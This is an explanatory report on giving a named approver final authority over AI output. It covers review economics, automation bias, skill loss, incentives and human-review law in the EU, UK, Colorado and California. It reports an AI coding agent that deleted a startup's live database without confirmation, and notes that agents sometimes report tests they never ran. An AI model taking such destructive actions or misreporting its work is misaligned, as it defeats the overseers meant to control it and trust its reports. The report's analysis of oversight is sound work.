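# Giving a Named Person Final Authority over AI-Assisted Work

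## What final authority over AI output consists of

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in consequential work require an identified person, called a named approver, to approve its output before the organisation accepts or acts on it. A bank may have an analyst accept or reject each money-laundering alert that a system has processed. A hospital may have a physician confirm a computer's reading of a retinal scan. Final authority is the power to accept, change, refuse or stop AI output without anyone else's agreement. Aviation, engineering and pharmaceutical manufacture had similar arrangements long before AI, partly because regulators can question a person and courts can penalise one, which they can hardly do to a machine. The arrangement is worth having only if the approver can and does use this authority.

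Suppose a retailer's customer database lists many people twice. The retailer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, to remove the duplicates. The agent writes a script that finds pairs of records with the same name and postal address, merges each pair and deletes the leftover record. Under company rules, no such change may reach the live database until Helen Marsh, an engineer, approves it. The script wrongly treats a father and son who share a name and address as one customer.

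### Checking, deciding and carrying out

Marsh can find the flaw only through verification, which means checking whether an AI output is correct and fit for its purpose. She might run the script on a copy of the database, read a sample of the merged pairs and compare dates of birth. Even a script that correctly merged only true duplicates could be unfit, because it could wreck the billing system if old invoices point to customer numbers that no longer exist. Execution means putting the output into effect, here by running the script on the live data. Marsh makes her decision after verification and before execution. A colleague may do the testing for her, and a deployment tool may run the script once she has agreed.

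Marsh's approval has force only if the work cannot be carried out until she gives it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent erased the live database of a startup, PocketOS. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), the hosting company's interface let a single command delete a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and the agent's access tokens let it reach the live environment from the test one. Nobody at PocketOS had a chance to refuse the deletion. Marsh would be in the same position if the retailer's agent held a password for the live database, because only its instructions would keep it from acting without her approval.

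If the script really can't run without Marsh's approval, she has several powers. She can refuse it, which leaves the database unchanged. She can change it, say by adding date of birth to the matching rule, and approve her own version. She can also stop it halfway through, although this helps little unless someone has built a way to undo the part that has already run. Each of these is an override, a human decision that departs from what the AI recommended or was about to do. The power to order is separate, and includes directing the agent to do a different job or telling a colleague to run another test. An approver may not have this power at all. Marsh might be entitled to reject every script but not to demand a better one, in which case managers who want the duplicates gone will come to see her as the obstacle.

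### Where the person stands in the process

The usual vocabulary for these arrangements appears in writing about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop" of selecting and attacking a target. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) defines the same three levels for finance and adds a fourth, "human support", for AI that only advises. The four levels apply to the retailer as follows.

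| Arrangement | What happens with the duplicates | If Marsh does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI only advises | The agent lists suspected duplicates; Marsh decides and makes any change herself | The database stays as it is |
| Human-in-the-loop | The agent prepares the script and may run it only after Marsh approves | The script waits |
| Human-on-the-loop | The agent runs the script by itself; Marsh watches and can intervene | The script runs to the end |
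| Human-out-of-the-loop | The agent runs the script with no human part in it | The script runs to the end |

The right-hand column matters most in practice. If Marsh is inattentive, the company's work is delayed when she is in the loop, but it goes unchecked when she is on the loop, where her only power is to stop it. For this reason, Human Rights Watch counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous when human supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee an effective check either, because a person can give consent without thinking.

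People also use the labels loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe human-in-the-loop as real-time feedback that guides or corrects a system, which is weaker than a requirement of consent. They add "human-in-command", where humans keep ultimate authority over the system, including its objectives. A director who decides whether the retailer should use an agent at all is in command in this sense, but may never see a script. Prove AI, a company that sells AI oversight tools, points out that a bank could apply the label "human in the loop" to any of four ways of handling money-laundering alerts. An analyst could approve every alert before anything happens, see only the alerts above a risk threshold, check a sample afterwards, or sign off a whole batch at the end of the month. Only the analyst who approves every alert beforehand has a veto over each one. Prove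 AI also points out that somebody could raise the threshold, so that a person sees a smaller share of alerts, without changing the bank's description of its controls. Neither point depends on how many banks use each method, which Prove AI doesn't report.

### What a name adds

The retailer could have left the approval to "the database team" or "the engineer on call". A team of six can approve a script that none of them has read, because each assumes another did. A role is more specific, provided the company records who filled it at the time. Naming Marsh settles in advance who has to decide. The company can then check her qualifications, and if a customer complains, it knows who can explain what happened. However, approvals stop when Marsh is ill, unless the company has named a deputy with the same powers.

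*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for large language models (AI systems that generate text), uses "role clarity" to mean whether a control leads to a named person or body who must answer. It reports that organisations routinely deploy these systems without such a person or body. It also finds that writers who call for human oversight tend not to specify who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Naming Marsh settles who reviews but leaves the evidence and the authority open, so a company can name an approver and still have specified very little. The review does not show that named individuals catch more errors than teams do, and it notes that the governance literature measures neither oversight nor redress. For now, the case for naming someone is mainly that a known person can answer for the work afterwards.

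### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Authority is the power to decide. Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly, such as testing the script before it runs. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Chaturvedi and colleagues, following the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, treat it as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its actions to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Marsh's forum might be her manager, an audit committee or a data protection regulator. Legal liability is narrower, and exists where a court or regulator can impose damages, a fine or some other legal sanction. Marsh can be accountable without being legally liable, since a manager can take away her approval rights even if she has broken no law.

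One person can hold some of these without the rest. A tester who must run the script on a copy but cannot block it has responsibility without authority. If Marsh approves the script carelessly, she had the authority and must account to her employer for that decision, but the customers who lost their records will normally claim against the retailer, which carries most of the liability. Marsh is worst off if a manager can push the script through over her objection and the log still lists her as approver, because she then answers for a decision she had no power to make. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for failures that began in an opaque AI system.

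Liability among organisations is a separate dispute. It concerns the deployer, which is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as distinct from the one that built it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 334 financial firms, 134 AI vendors and 130 regulators where primary accountability for AI-related harm should lie. Among regulators, 38% chose the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Shared or joint liability was the choice of 22% of firms and 24% of vendors, but only 9% of regulators. Under shared liability, each party answers only for its own part of the harm, while under joint liability a claimant can hold any one party responsible for all of it. The Centre's results have no category for the individual who approved the output, and a regulator can hold a bank fully responsible without settling what happens to the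 analyst who gave the approval.

An approver's authority always has limits, even when a job description calls it absolute. The retailer employs Marsh and can move her to another post. The law also limits what she may approve. If tax rules require the company to keep certain invoices, her consent to deleting them has no legal effect. Her time to review is limited too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance judges that the volume and speed of AI-generated code are making manual review increasingly ineffective, though this is its reading of a trend and it gives no failure rate. Marsh can also only decide on what she sees. If she has only the agent's summary of the script, her authority does not in practice extend to a flaw the summary omits. Within these limits, her authority is final because nobody else has to agree.

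### Three older models

US aviation rules come closest to giving one person command. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an emergency that demands immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must report the departure in writing if the regulator asks. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the pilot in command must also hold the appropriate certificate and have been designated before or during the flight.

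Even this authority has limits. Under the eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot who has obtained a clearance from air traffic control generally may not deviate from it without an amended one. The exceptions include an emergency and an avoidance instruction from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, so in at least one case an automated warning entitles a pilot to depart from a human controller's order. A pilot who uses emergency authority may also still be held responsible for violations. AOPA's *Legal Briefing* distinguishes a pilot caught by bad weather despite careful preparation, whose violations the authorities will excuse, from one who caused the emergency by preparing poorly.

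The engineer who seals drawings has a smaller power and exercises it earlier. In the United States, state licensing laws reserve the design of many structures to licensed professional engineers, who sign the final drawings and stamp them with a personal seal. By sealing them, the engineer attests to having prepared the work or had direct control over it. An engineer who is not satisfied can withhold the seal, and where the law requires one, the building authority will not accept the drawings without it. This power does not give the engineer command of the building site, where a contractor carries out the design and other people usually have the power to halt construction.

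Medicines regulation in the European Union separates verification, approval and execution most clearly. Every holder of a manufacturing authorisation must name at least one Qualified Person with the education and experience that EU directives require, according to *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?*, a notice on an industry news site. In a 2013 draft of its guidance, the European Commission divided the release of a batch into checking its manufacture and testing (verification), certification by the Qualified Person (approval), and assignment of release status, which frees the batch for sale (execution). The draft let the Qualified Person delegate the assignment of release status. NSF-DBA, a consultancy, welcomed the clarification because some national authorities had been insisting that the Qualified Person do it.

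The final guidance, the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), took effect in April 2016. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* reports that the Qualified Person must personally ensure that certain duties are fulfilled, but may delegate the work behind many others if there is continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". The Qualified Person need not read the batch documentation, though all records should be available, according to *Who should review a Batch Record?*. Ultimate responsibility for the medicine stays with the company that holds the marketing authorisation. The role seems likely to last, because the EU's new medicines legislation still sets conditions for qualifying. That legislation is expected to apply from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

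Marsh is more like the Qualified Person than the pilot. She judges a product she did not make, largely from records and other people's tests, and the value of her signature depends on how good her reasons are for relying on them.

### What makes an approval real

Automation bias and rubber-stamping can both leave a person with final authority only on paper. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Marsh would show it if she noticed that two merged records had different dates of birth but assumed the agent must have allowed for this. Rubber-stamping is approving work without a real check, as when she accepts the fortieth script of the day without opening it. The two need different remedies, because an approver can look carefully and still defer to the software, or can rubber-stamp its work just to clear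 the queue, without trusting it at all. Laws try to exclude approval that is only a formality by requiring meaningful human review, though each words the standard differently.

Counting overrides will not reveal either failure. Suppose Marsh receives 1,000 scripts in a year, 50 of them harmful. She stops 30 of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects or changes 95 of the 950 good ones, so she overrides the agent 125 times. Her catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the reviewer stops, is 60%. Her false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes, is 10%. A colleague who rejected every eighth script without reading any would also override the agent 125 times, but would stop only about six of the harmful scripts.

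Five conditions determine whether an approver in Marsh's position can do better than that colleague. Even if an organisation meets four of them, the approval can still be meaningless.

1. Competence. The approver understands the work and the ways in which the AI tends to fail at it. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observe that these are different kinds of expertise, and that organisations often put a human in the loop without deciding which they need. Marsh may know databases thoroughly and not know that agents sometimes report tests they never ran.

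2. Information. The approver can see the output itself and enough independent evidence to judge it. For Marsh this means the script, the affected records and the test results, in addition to the agent's account of them.

3. Time. If the agent submits 60 scripts a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes, Marsh needs 20 hours a day. Either the company appoints more approvers, or most of the scripts go through unchecked.

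4. Power to refuse. A refusal actually prevents execution, and no one can quietly route around it. Dinstein and Kim separate the reviewer who can override a tool from one who can merely observe and report a fault. A company that gives Marsh only a comment box has made her an observer.

5. Protection from penalty for refusing. The approver does not lose pay, standing or the job for a refusal made in good faith, including one that later turns out to have been unnecessary. If Marsh's bonus depends on how many scripts go live by Friday, she keeps the formal power to refuse and pays for it each time she uses it.

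## Theory of when a final human check reduces harm

An approver who is competent, well informed and free to refuse can still do the organisation more harm than good, because every review takes time and some reviews block work that was fine. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected value to choose between people and machines as failure detectors. Its criterion combines each detector's misses and false alarms with the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and with the probability that a failure occurs. A similar formula shows when it is worth having Helen Marsh approve the AI agent's work before it reaches the retailer's live database.

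### The net value of one review

With probability e, the AI's error rate, an output is wrong. The reviewer then stops it with probability d, the catch rate, and averts harm worth H, so the expected gain is e·d·H. With probability 1−e the output is right, and the reviewer overrides it anyway with probability f, the false override rate, at a loss of G. The review costs c in every case. The net value of reviewing one output is therefore

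V = e·d·H − (1−e)·f·G − c

Review lowers the expected loss when V is above zero. It breaks even, with V at zero, when the error rate e equals (c + f·G) / (d·H + f·G).

Suppose Marsh catches 60% of harmful scripts and wrongly overrides 3% of good ones. These numbers are illustrative, and measured catch rates vary by task. A harmful script that goes live costs the retailer $5,000, a blocked good script costs $50 in delay, and each check takes $20 of Marsh's time.

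| Per 1,000 scripts | AI wrong 2% of the time | AI wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scripts | 20 | 2 |
| Caught | 12 | about 1 |
| Passed | 8 | about 1 |
| Good scripts blocked | about 29 | about 30 |
| Share of overrides that are mistaken | 71% | 96% |
| Net value of review | about +$38,500 | about −$15,500 |

Review breaks even here at an error rate of about 0.7%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for data that software reads from financial documents. Review pays only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. With Marsh's figures, it must lower the rate by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the AI errs only 0.2% of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error and blocked no good scripts would lose the retailer money. But if a harmful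 script cost $50,000, Marsh's review of that same AI would be worth about $38.50 a script, so a company can't use one error rate to decide when to stop reviewing all its work.

### What the terms leave out

The error rate e is an average that nobody knows in advance. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that an organisation needs 352 consecutive audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The retailer would have to check several hundred scripts thoroughly before it knew it could stop, and arguably start again when the agent's maker changed the underlying model.

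The catch rate d averages over easy and hard errors. Suppose 12 of the 20 harmful scripts contain blatant errors, of which Marsh catches 90%, and eight contain subtle ones, of which she catches 15%. She stops 12 scripts in all, or 60%. If a new version of the agent makes no blatant errors, she will stop about one of the remaining eight. Her catch rate has fallen to 15% although she works as before, so a catch rate measured on an old system may be far higher than her rate on its successor.

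H is also an average, so it can obscure a rare, irreversible error. H should include only harm that nobody else would have prevented. If the billing team would have noticed the missing customers the next morning and restored them from a backup, Marsh's catch prevented only one day's disruption.

The terms f and G represent a false override as a delay, but a reviewer who "corrects" a good script can introduce a fault, and G may then be as large as H. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists errors introduced during review and queueing delay among the things its model may need to include. The term c omits queueing delay if it covers only the reviewer's wages.

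### Why reviewers stop checking a better AI

When the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, Marsh's correct overrides fall tenfold because there are a tenth as many bad scripts to catch. Her mistaken overrides hardly change, since the number of good scripts is almost the same. She is as skilled as before, but 96% of her overrides are now wrong, and she and her colleagues notice this. Only about 1 in every 1,000 checks achieves more than clicking "approve" immediately would have.

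Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" to mean the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. They hypothesize that repeated good results widen the gap and that severe failures may be too rare to close it, but they don't estimate the size of this effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a simpler reason for shallow review: reading every changed line and running the tests takes far more effort than approving, so shallow review becomes rational once the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

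Sometimes a worker is right not to check. In Lijo's model, a worker searches a draft for a defect and takes five minutes on average to find one if it exists. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate checks less as the AI improves, and defects still escape at a rate of 0.85%. An improvement from 20% to 2% saves about 11 minutes of checking per task but doesn't reduce the number of defects that escape.

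The danger is that the worker misjudges the AI's error rate. If she believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does, and the true rate is high enough that she still checks a little, ten times as many defects escape. She appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra defects leave the organisation 33.5 minutes worse off overall. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor loses only seven minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, which provides little evidence about people. The reviewer passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs when given an error rate ten times too low, and in none when given the true rate.

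Lijo's worker also treats the cost of an escaped defect as her own. Marsh, like most employees, doesn't pay it. Suppose the retailer gives her a bonus for each script that turns out correct. Extra care affects whether she earns the bonus only when the agent was wrong, so if errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be ten times larger to motivate the same care. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme where pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output and can't fall below zero, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

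Yin and colleagues' result extends earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that Bastani and Cachon showed a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues suggest planting a known share of errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. In their simplest case, the catch rate equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the value of the bonus to the reviewer, whatever the AI's own error rate. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

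### How much a reviewer can check

In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can do 32 checks of 15 minutes or 300 checks of 96 seconds. Naito (2026) states the general limit in *Flow-by-Flow*, which is that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If the agent submits 300 scripts a day and each needs 15 minutes, the checks take 75 hours, more than nine reviewers can do in a day. Marsh alone must leave 268 scripts waiting each day, let them through unread, or skim all 300.

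Lijo's search model can be used to compare reading a few scripts well with skimming them all. It assumes that every minute of looking has the same chance of revealing a flaw not yet found. If a reviewer finds 60% of flaws in 15 minutes, she finds about 9% in 96 seconds. At a 2% error rate, six of the day's 300 scripts are harmful. Marsh would catch 0.4 of them on average by checking 32 scripts thoroughly and 0.6 by skimming all 300, but by skimming she would also approve more than five harmful scripts a day. The model probably overstates how much skimming catches, because a fault that appears only when she runs the script on a copy of the database may take ten minutes to find, with no chance of finding it sooner.

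Hiring helps for a while, but Naito shows that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and staff by a fixed number, the work eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant staff delays that point by 2.6 years. Naito calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patent examination and peer review. The retailer has an easier remedy because it controls the agent and can cap the number of scripts.

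Reviewers could also check only the doubtful answers, if they knew which those were. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work. When a tool didn't report its confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any answers, so all of them needed review. When the tool had to cite sources and report its confidence, the share needing review fell to about 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. For Marsh, reviewing 49% would still take 37 hours a day. The saving also depends on how well reported confidence predicts accuracy, and when the tools summarised real company filings, it separated right from wrong answers little better than chance.

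### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors. However, the errors that the first reviewer misses are likely to be the harder ones. If the second reviewer misses 70% of those, both miss 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. The second reviewer then raises the catch rate from 60% to 72%, instead of to 84%.

Whether the second reviewer is worth having can depend on that difference. Suppose the agent has a 2% error rate and a colleague rechecks every script that Marsh approves, at the same $20 a check and with the same 3% false override rate. The second check leaves the retailer about $3,400 better off per 1,000 scripts if the misses are independent, and about $8,600 worse off if they are related in the way just described.

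Two reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors when both rely on the agent's summary, trained in the same place, or relax because the other is also checking. Using another AI as the second reviewer doesn't guarantee independence either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. EU law requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but a second person's approval doesn't guarantee any particular improvement.

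### Bainbridge on the loss of skill

So far, this section has treated the reviewer's ability as a fixed number. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself wears down that ability. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

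Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use, and an understanding of the process that people acquire only by running it and seeing what happens. Operators also tend to take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

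Watching is no easier. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the decision, since the human monitor then has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

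Not all of this applies to Marsh. She can leave a script waiting while she thinks, whereas a plant operator may have seconds. She can also tell from the dates of birth that the agent has merged a father with his son, without having to write a better script than the agent. The impossible task is a greater threat where no independent test exists, as when someone must approve a forecast. But Marsh is still at risk of losing skill, because after two years of approving scripts and writing none, she may no longer recognise the subtle faults.

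Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this, assuming that workers learn from the AI's failures and lose skill when they are not involved. From the same assumptions, *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates that the smallest share of cases people must work on to keep their skill is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning from failures and γ the speed of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, people must handle half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The paper's own figure for radiology is more than nine in ten, which would give up much of what the AI saves. The result weakens if people also learn from checking correct output,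 but disappears only if that teaches them as much as diagnosing a failure.

A company may even choose to let its staff's checking skill decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff work with an automated checker. In the model's illustrative results, staff with the best checker detect 99.3% of errors while it works, compared with 86.8% for staff with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker finds that routine practice is no longer worthwhile. When the checker first fails, the modelled detection rate is 21.5% at that organisation and 75.0% at the one with the weakest checker. In the closest medical evidence the paper cites, doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. That study could not separate lost skill from changes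 in effort or in the patients.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either through a short period of manual control each shift or on a simulator. US nuclear regulators have a similar rule, which requires licensed reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep active status. Marsh might write one script a week herself. Bainbridge would have been warier of planted errors, because she warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

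### Penalties

The retailer could instead fine Marsh for each harmful script she approves. Like the bonus, the fine would have to grow tenfold when errors become ten times rarer, and it might soon exceed what an employee could pay. Fining her only for misses also makes rejecting scripts the safe choice. In Gan and Gan's illustration, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises the detection rate after a checker failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no gain in skill. With a 20% false alarm rate and an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer would block about 200 good scripts in every 1,000.

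In a formal model published in September 2026, Bauer considers a firm that sells AI-produced work and claims to keep people who can step in when the AI fails. Clients can't see whether those people are still capable, but the firm's promise to pay a large penalty for failure can be evidence that they are, because a firm without capable staff would have to pay too often. The penalty must exceed the client's loss, since the client won't be able to prove every failure. A client who can prove only half of them needs a penalty of twice the loss to recover its losses on average.

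Courts limit such penalties. In English law, a clause of this kind fails if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer makes three assumptions about how judges will apply that test:

1. A court that accepts the upkeep of human capability as a legitimate interest enforces the whole penalty. Otherwise it enforces only compensation for the actual loss.
2. A court accepts that interest only if clauses of this type, at the penalty the market expects courts to enforce, can really distinguish capable firms from the rest.
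3. Cases differ in how large a penalty this takes.

Expectations then become self-fulfilling. With Bauer's figures for England, if the market expects courts to enforce less than 1.77 times the loss, the expected penalty falls to compensation alone, and no clause can then show that the human backup is real. If the market expects more than 1.77 times, the expected penalty rises to four times the loss. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push expectations below 1.77, and restoring the insurance would not normally bring them back above it.

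Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy and discloses that interest, knows of no court that has ruled on the central premise of the second assumption. The model also omits the reviewer's choice of how carefully to check. It shows when a penalty can prove that a firm maintains human oversight, but gives no reason to think that fining an individual reviewer would make her catch a larger share of errors.

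*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* comes closer to Marsh's position. In its model, a manufacturer chooses the quality of an algorithm, and the operator who buys it chooses how much effort to put into her own judgement. If she overestimates the algorithm's accuracy, making her strictly liable for harm is not the best rule, because the manufacturer will exploit her mistake and invest too little in quality. In a later version of the model, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) find that sharing liability may lead a user who was making too little effort to make more. Making the approver bear the whole penalty could therefore increase the rate of errors she is supposed to prevent.

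### Non-delegable junctures

Bonuses, practice and penalties are all meant to keep a person alert. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes relying on the structure of the work instead. It defines "non-delegable junctures" as stages whose quality standards people must write, and which nobody should hand to an AI however capable it becomes. Its example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as interview transcripts into categories. A person must choose the background knowledge the AI uses, refine the category definitions, and validate the interpretation in discussion with others. The software enforces this with fixed process steps and a body of knowledge that the AI can't alter. One agent helps develop the method and a separate one applies it. Each step leaves an audit record that doesn't depend on the AI's account of its own reasoning.

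The proposal suits agents in particular. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a person cannot approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. The retailer could have Marsh define what counts as a duplicate customer before the agent writes anything, and stop the agent from editing her definition. She would still use her knowledge of the data, but in one considered decision instead of hundreds of hurried ones.

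The person who defines what counts as a duplicate record could still get the definition wrong. If she decided that a shared name and address were enough, the agent would merge the records of a father and son who share both. Someone would also have to test the script, because her definition wouldn't reveal mistakes in how the agent applied it. Software can also require a person to act at a given stage without making her think about the decision. The argument for keeping a stage human is strongest where someone must decide what the organisation wants, and weaker where a test can show whether the work is correct.

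### Value beyond catching errors

In the formula, a check that changes nothing is only a loss, but it may still help by letting people ask for an explanation or contest the decision, and by deterring careless work. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that safety depends on errors staying visible and open to challenge, and recommend that operators justify important decisions in their own words. A customer whose record has vanished can ask Marsh why she approved the merger and ask someone to reverse it. A team that expects her questions may send her better scripts, which lowers e before she reads anything. Bainbridge also wrote that the public may refuse to accept high-risk systems in which humans have no role.

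The calculation should include these benefits as an extra term. If the agent's error rate is 0.2%, they would have to be worth at least $15.50 a script for Marsh's review to break even. They could easily be worth that much for some decisions, such as refusing someone medical treatment. But people can sometimes get an explanation and contest a decision without anyone having approved it in advance. If ten of the 1,000 scripts led to complaints and Marsh spent an hour investigating each, that would cost $800, compared with $20,000 for checking every script. The case for approval in advance is stronger when the harm can't be undone.

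Deterrence does need some checking, though a random sample might be enough. Deterrence is also hard to verify, because a reviewer who finds no errors may have frightened people into careful work or may have stopped looking. Planted errors could help tell the two apart. Explanation also depends on real review. If Marsh approved the script without opening it, she can tell the customer she approved it, but she has no reasons to give.

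## What laws require of the human reviewer

The new laws on human review don't cover most approvals like Helen Marsh's. They apply to decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat, not to merging two customer records. But suppose the retailer also buys an AI tool that scores and ranks 200 applicants for a post on Marsh's team, and Marsh decides whom to interview and hire. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Colorado and California all regulate this kind of decision. Their laws differ most in what the retailer gains if her review is real.

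### When a real review takes a decision outside the rules

The UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, places special conditions on a significant decision about a person only if the decision is "solely" automated, which Article 22A defines as having no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rely on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Article 22C gives the person the right to receive information about the decision, make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Parliament added these articles in 2025 to replace a stricter one, which had allowed solely automated decisions only with explicit consent, for a contract or under specific legal authority. If Marsh's involvement is meaningful, the retailer owes the applicants none of the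 Article 22C safeguards.

California's new privacy regulations similarly apply only to a tool that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the tool's output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A human is involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

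Colorado's threshold is lower. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers a tool that "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to jobs, housing, credit and other listed services. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, as a score easily can even when a person makes the decision. Health-care organisations and insurers are largely exempt, except as employers. The Act also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The retailer could avoid the Act by buying software that summarises applications without scoring them, although a summary that omits an applicant's best project may harm her as much as a low score.

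In the EU, Marsh's involvement doesn't release the retailer from any of its legal duties. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and companies that make or use high-risk systems must arrange human oversight as well as meet the Act's other requirements. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that doesn't materially influence decisions, such as one that performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. But in its draft view of the classification rules, the European Commission discusses a recruitment system that performs "core evaluative functions" and concludes that no exception applies, particularly because the system will materially influence the decision. On that reasoning, the ranking tool stays high-risk even though Marsh makes the final decision.

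| Law | What a real review by Marsh changes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing about the tool's high-risk status; oversight is itself a duty | 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The tool may fall outside the Act, if its score did not materially influence the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | The tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 |
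| UK GDPR | The safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply | Already in force |

The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

Outside the EU, then, a company has a reason to arrange real reviews, and an equally good reason to present a formality as one.

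### The reviewer's position and powers

Colorado comes closest to requiring a named approver. Its Act defines "meaningful human review" as review by an individual whom the deployer has designated and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. In the EU, *Article 26* of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The retailer could assign oversight to a whole team, since the same article lets deployers organise their own resources. The British and Californian tests describe what the human must be able to do, but don't require the company to appoint anyone in advance.

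Most of the EU's detail is in *Article 14*, also in the European Commission's edition, which mainly concerns how the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, designs it. The provider must make effective oversight possible while the system is in use, either by building measures into it or by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

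- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 requires that people be able to do these things, but it doesn't generally require anyone to do them for each output. A system that acts by itself while a person watches can therefore comply if the oversight is proportionate to the risk. The retailer could move Marsh from "in the loop" to "on the loop", letting the tool reject applicants automatically while she could reverse any rejection, and still argue that it had met the article.

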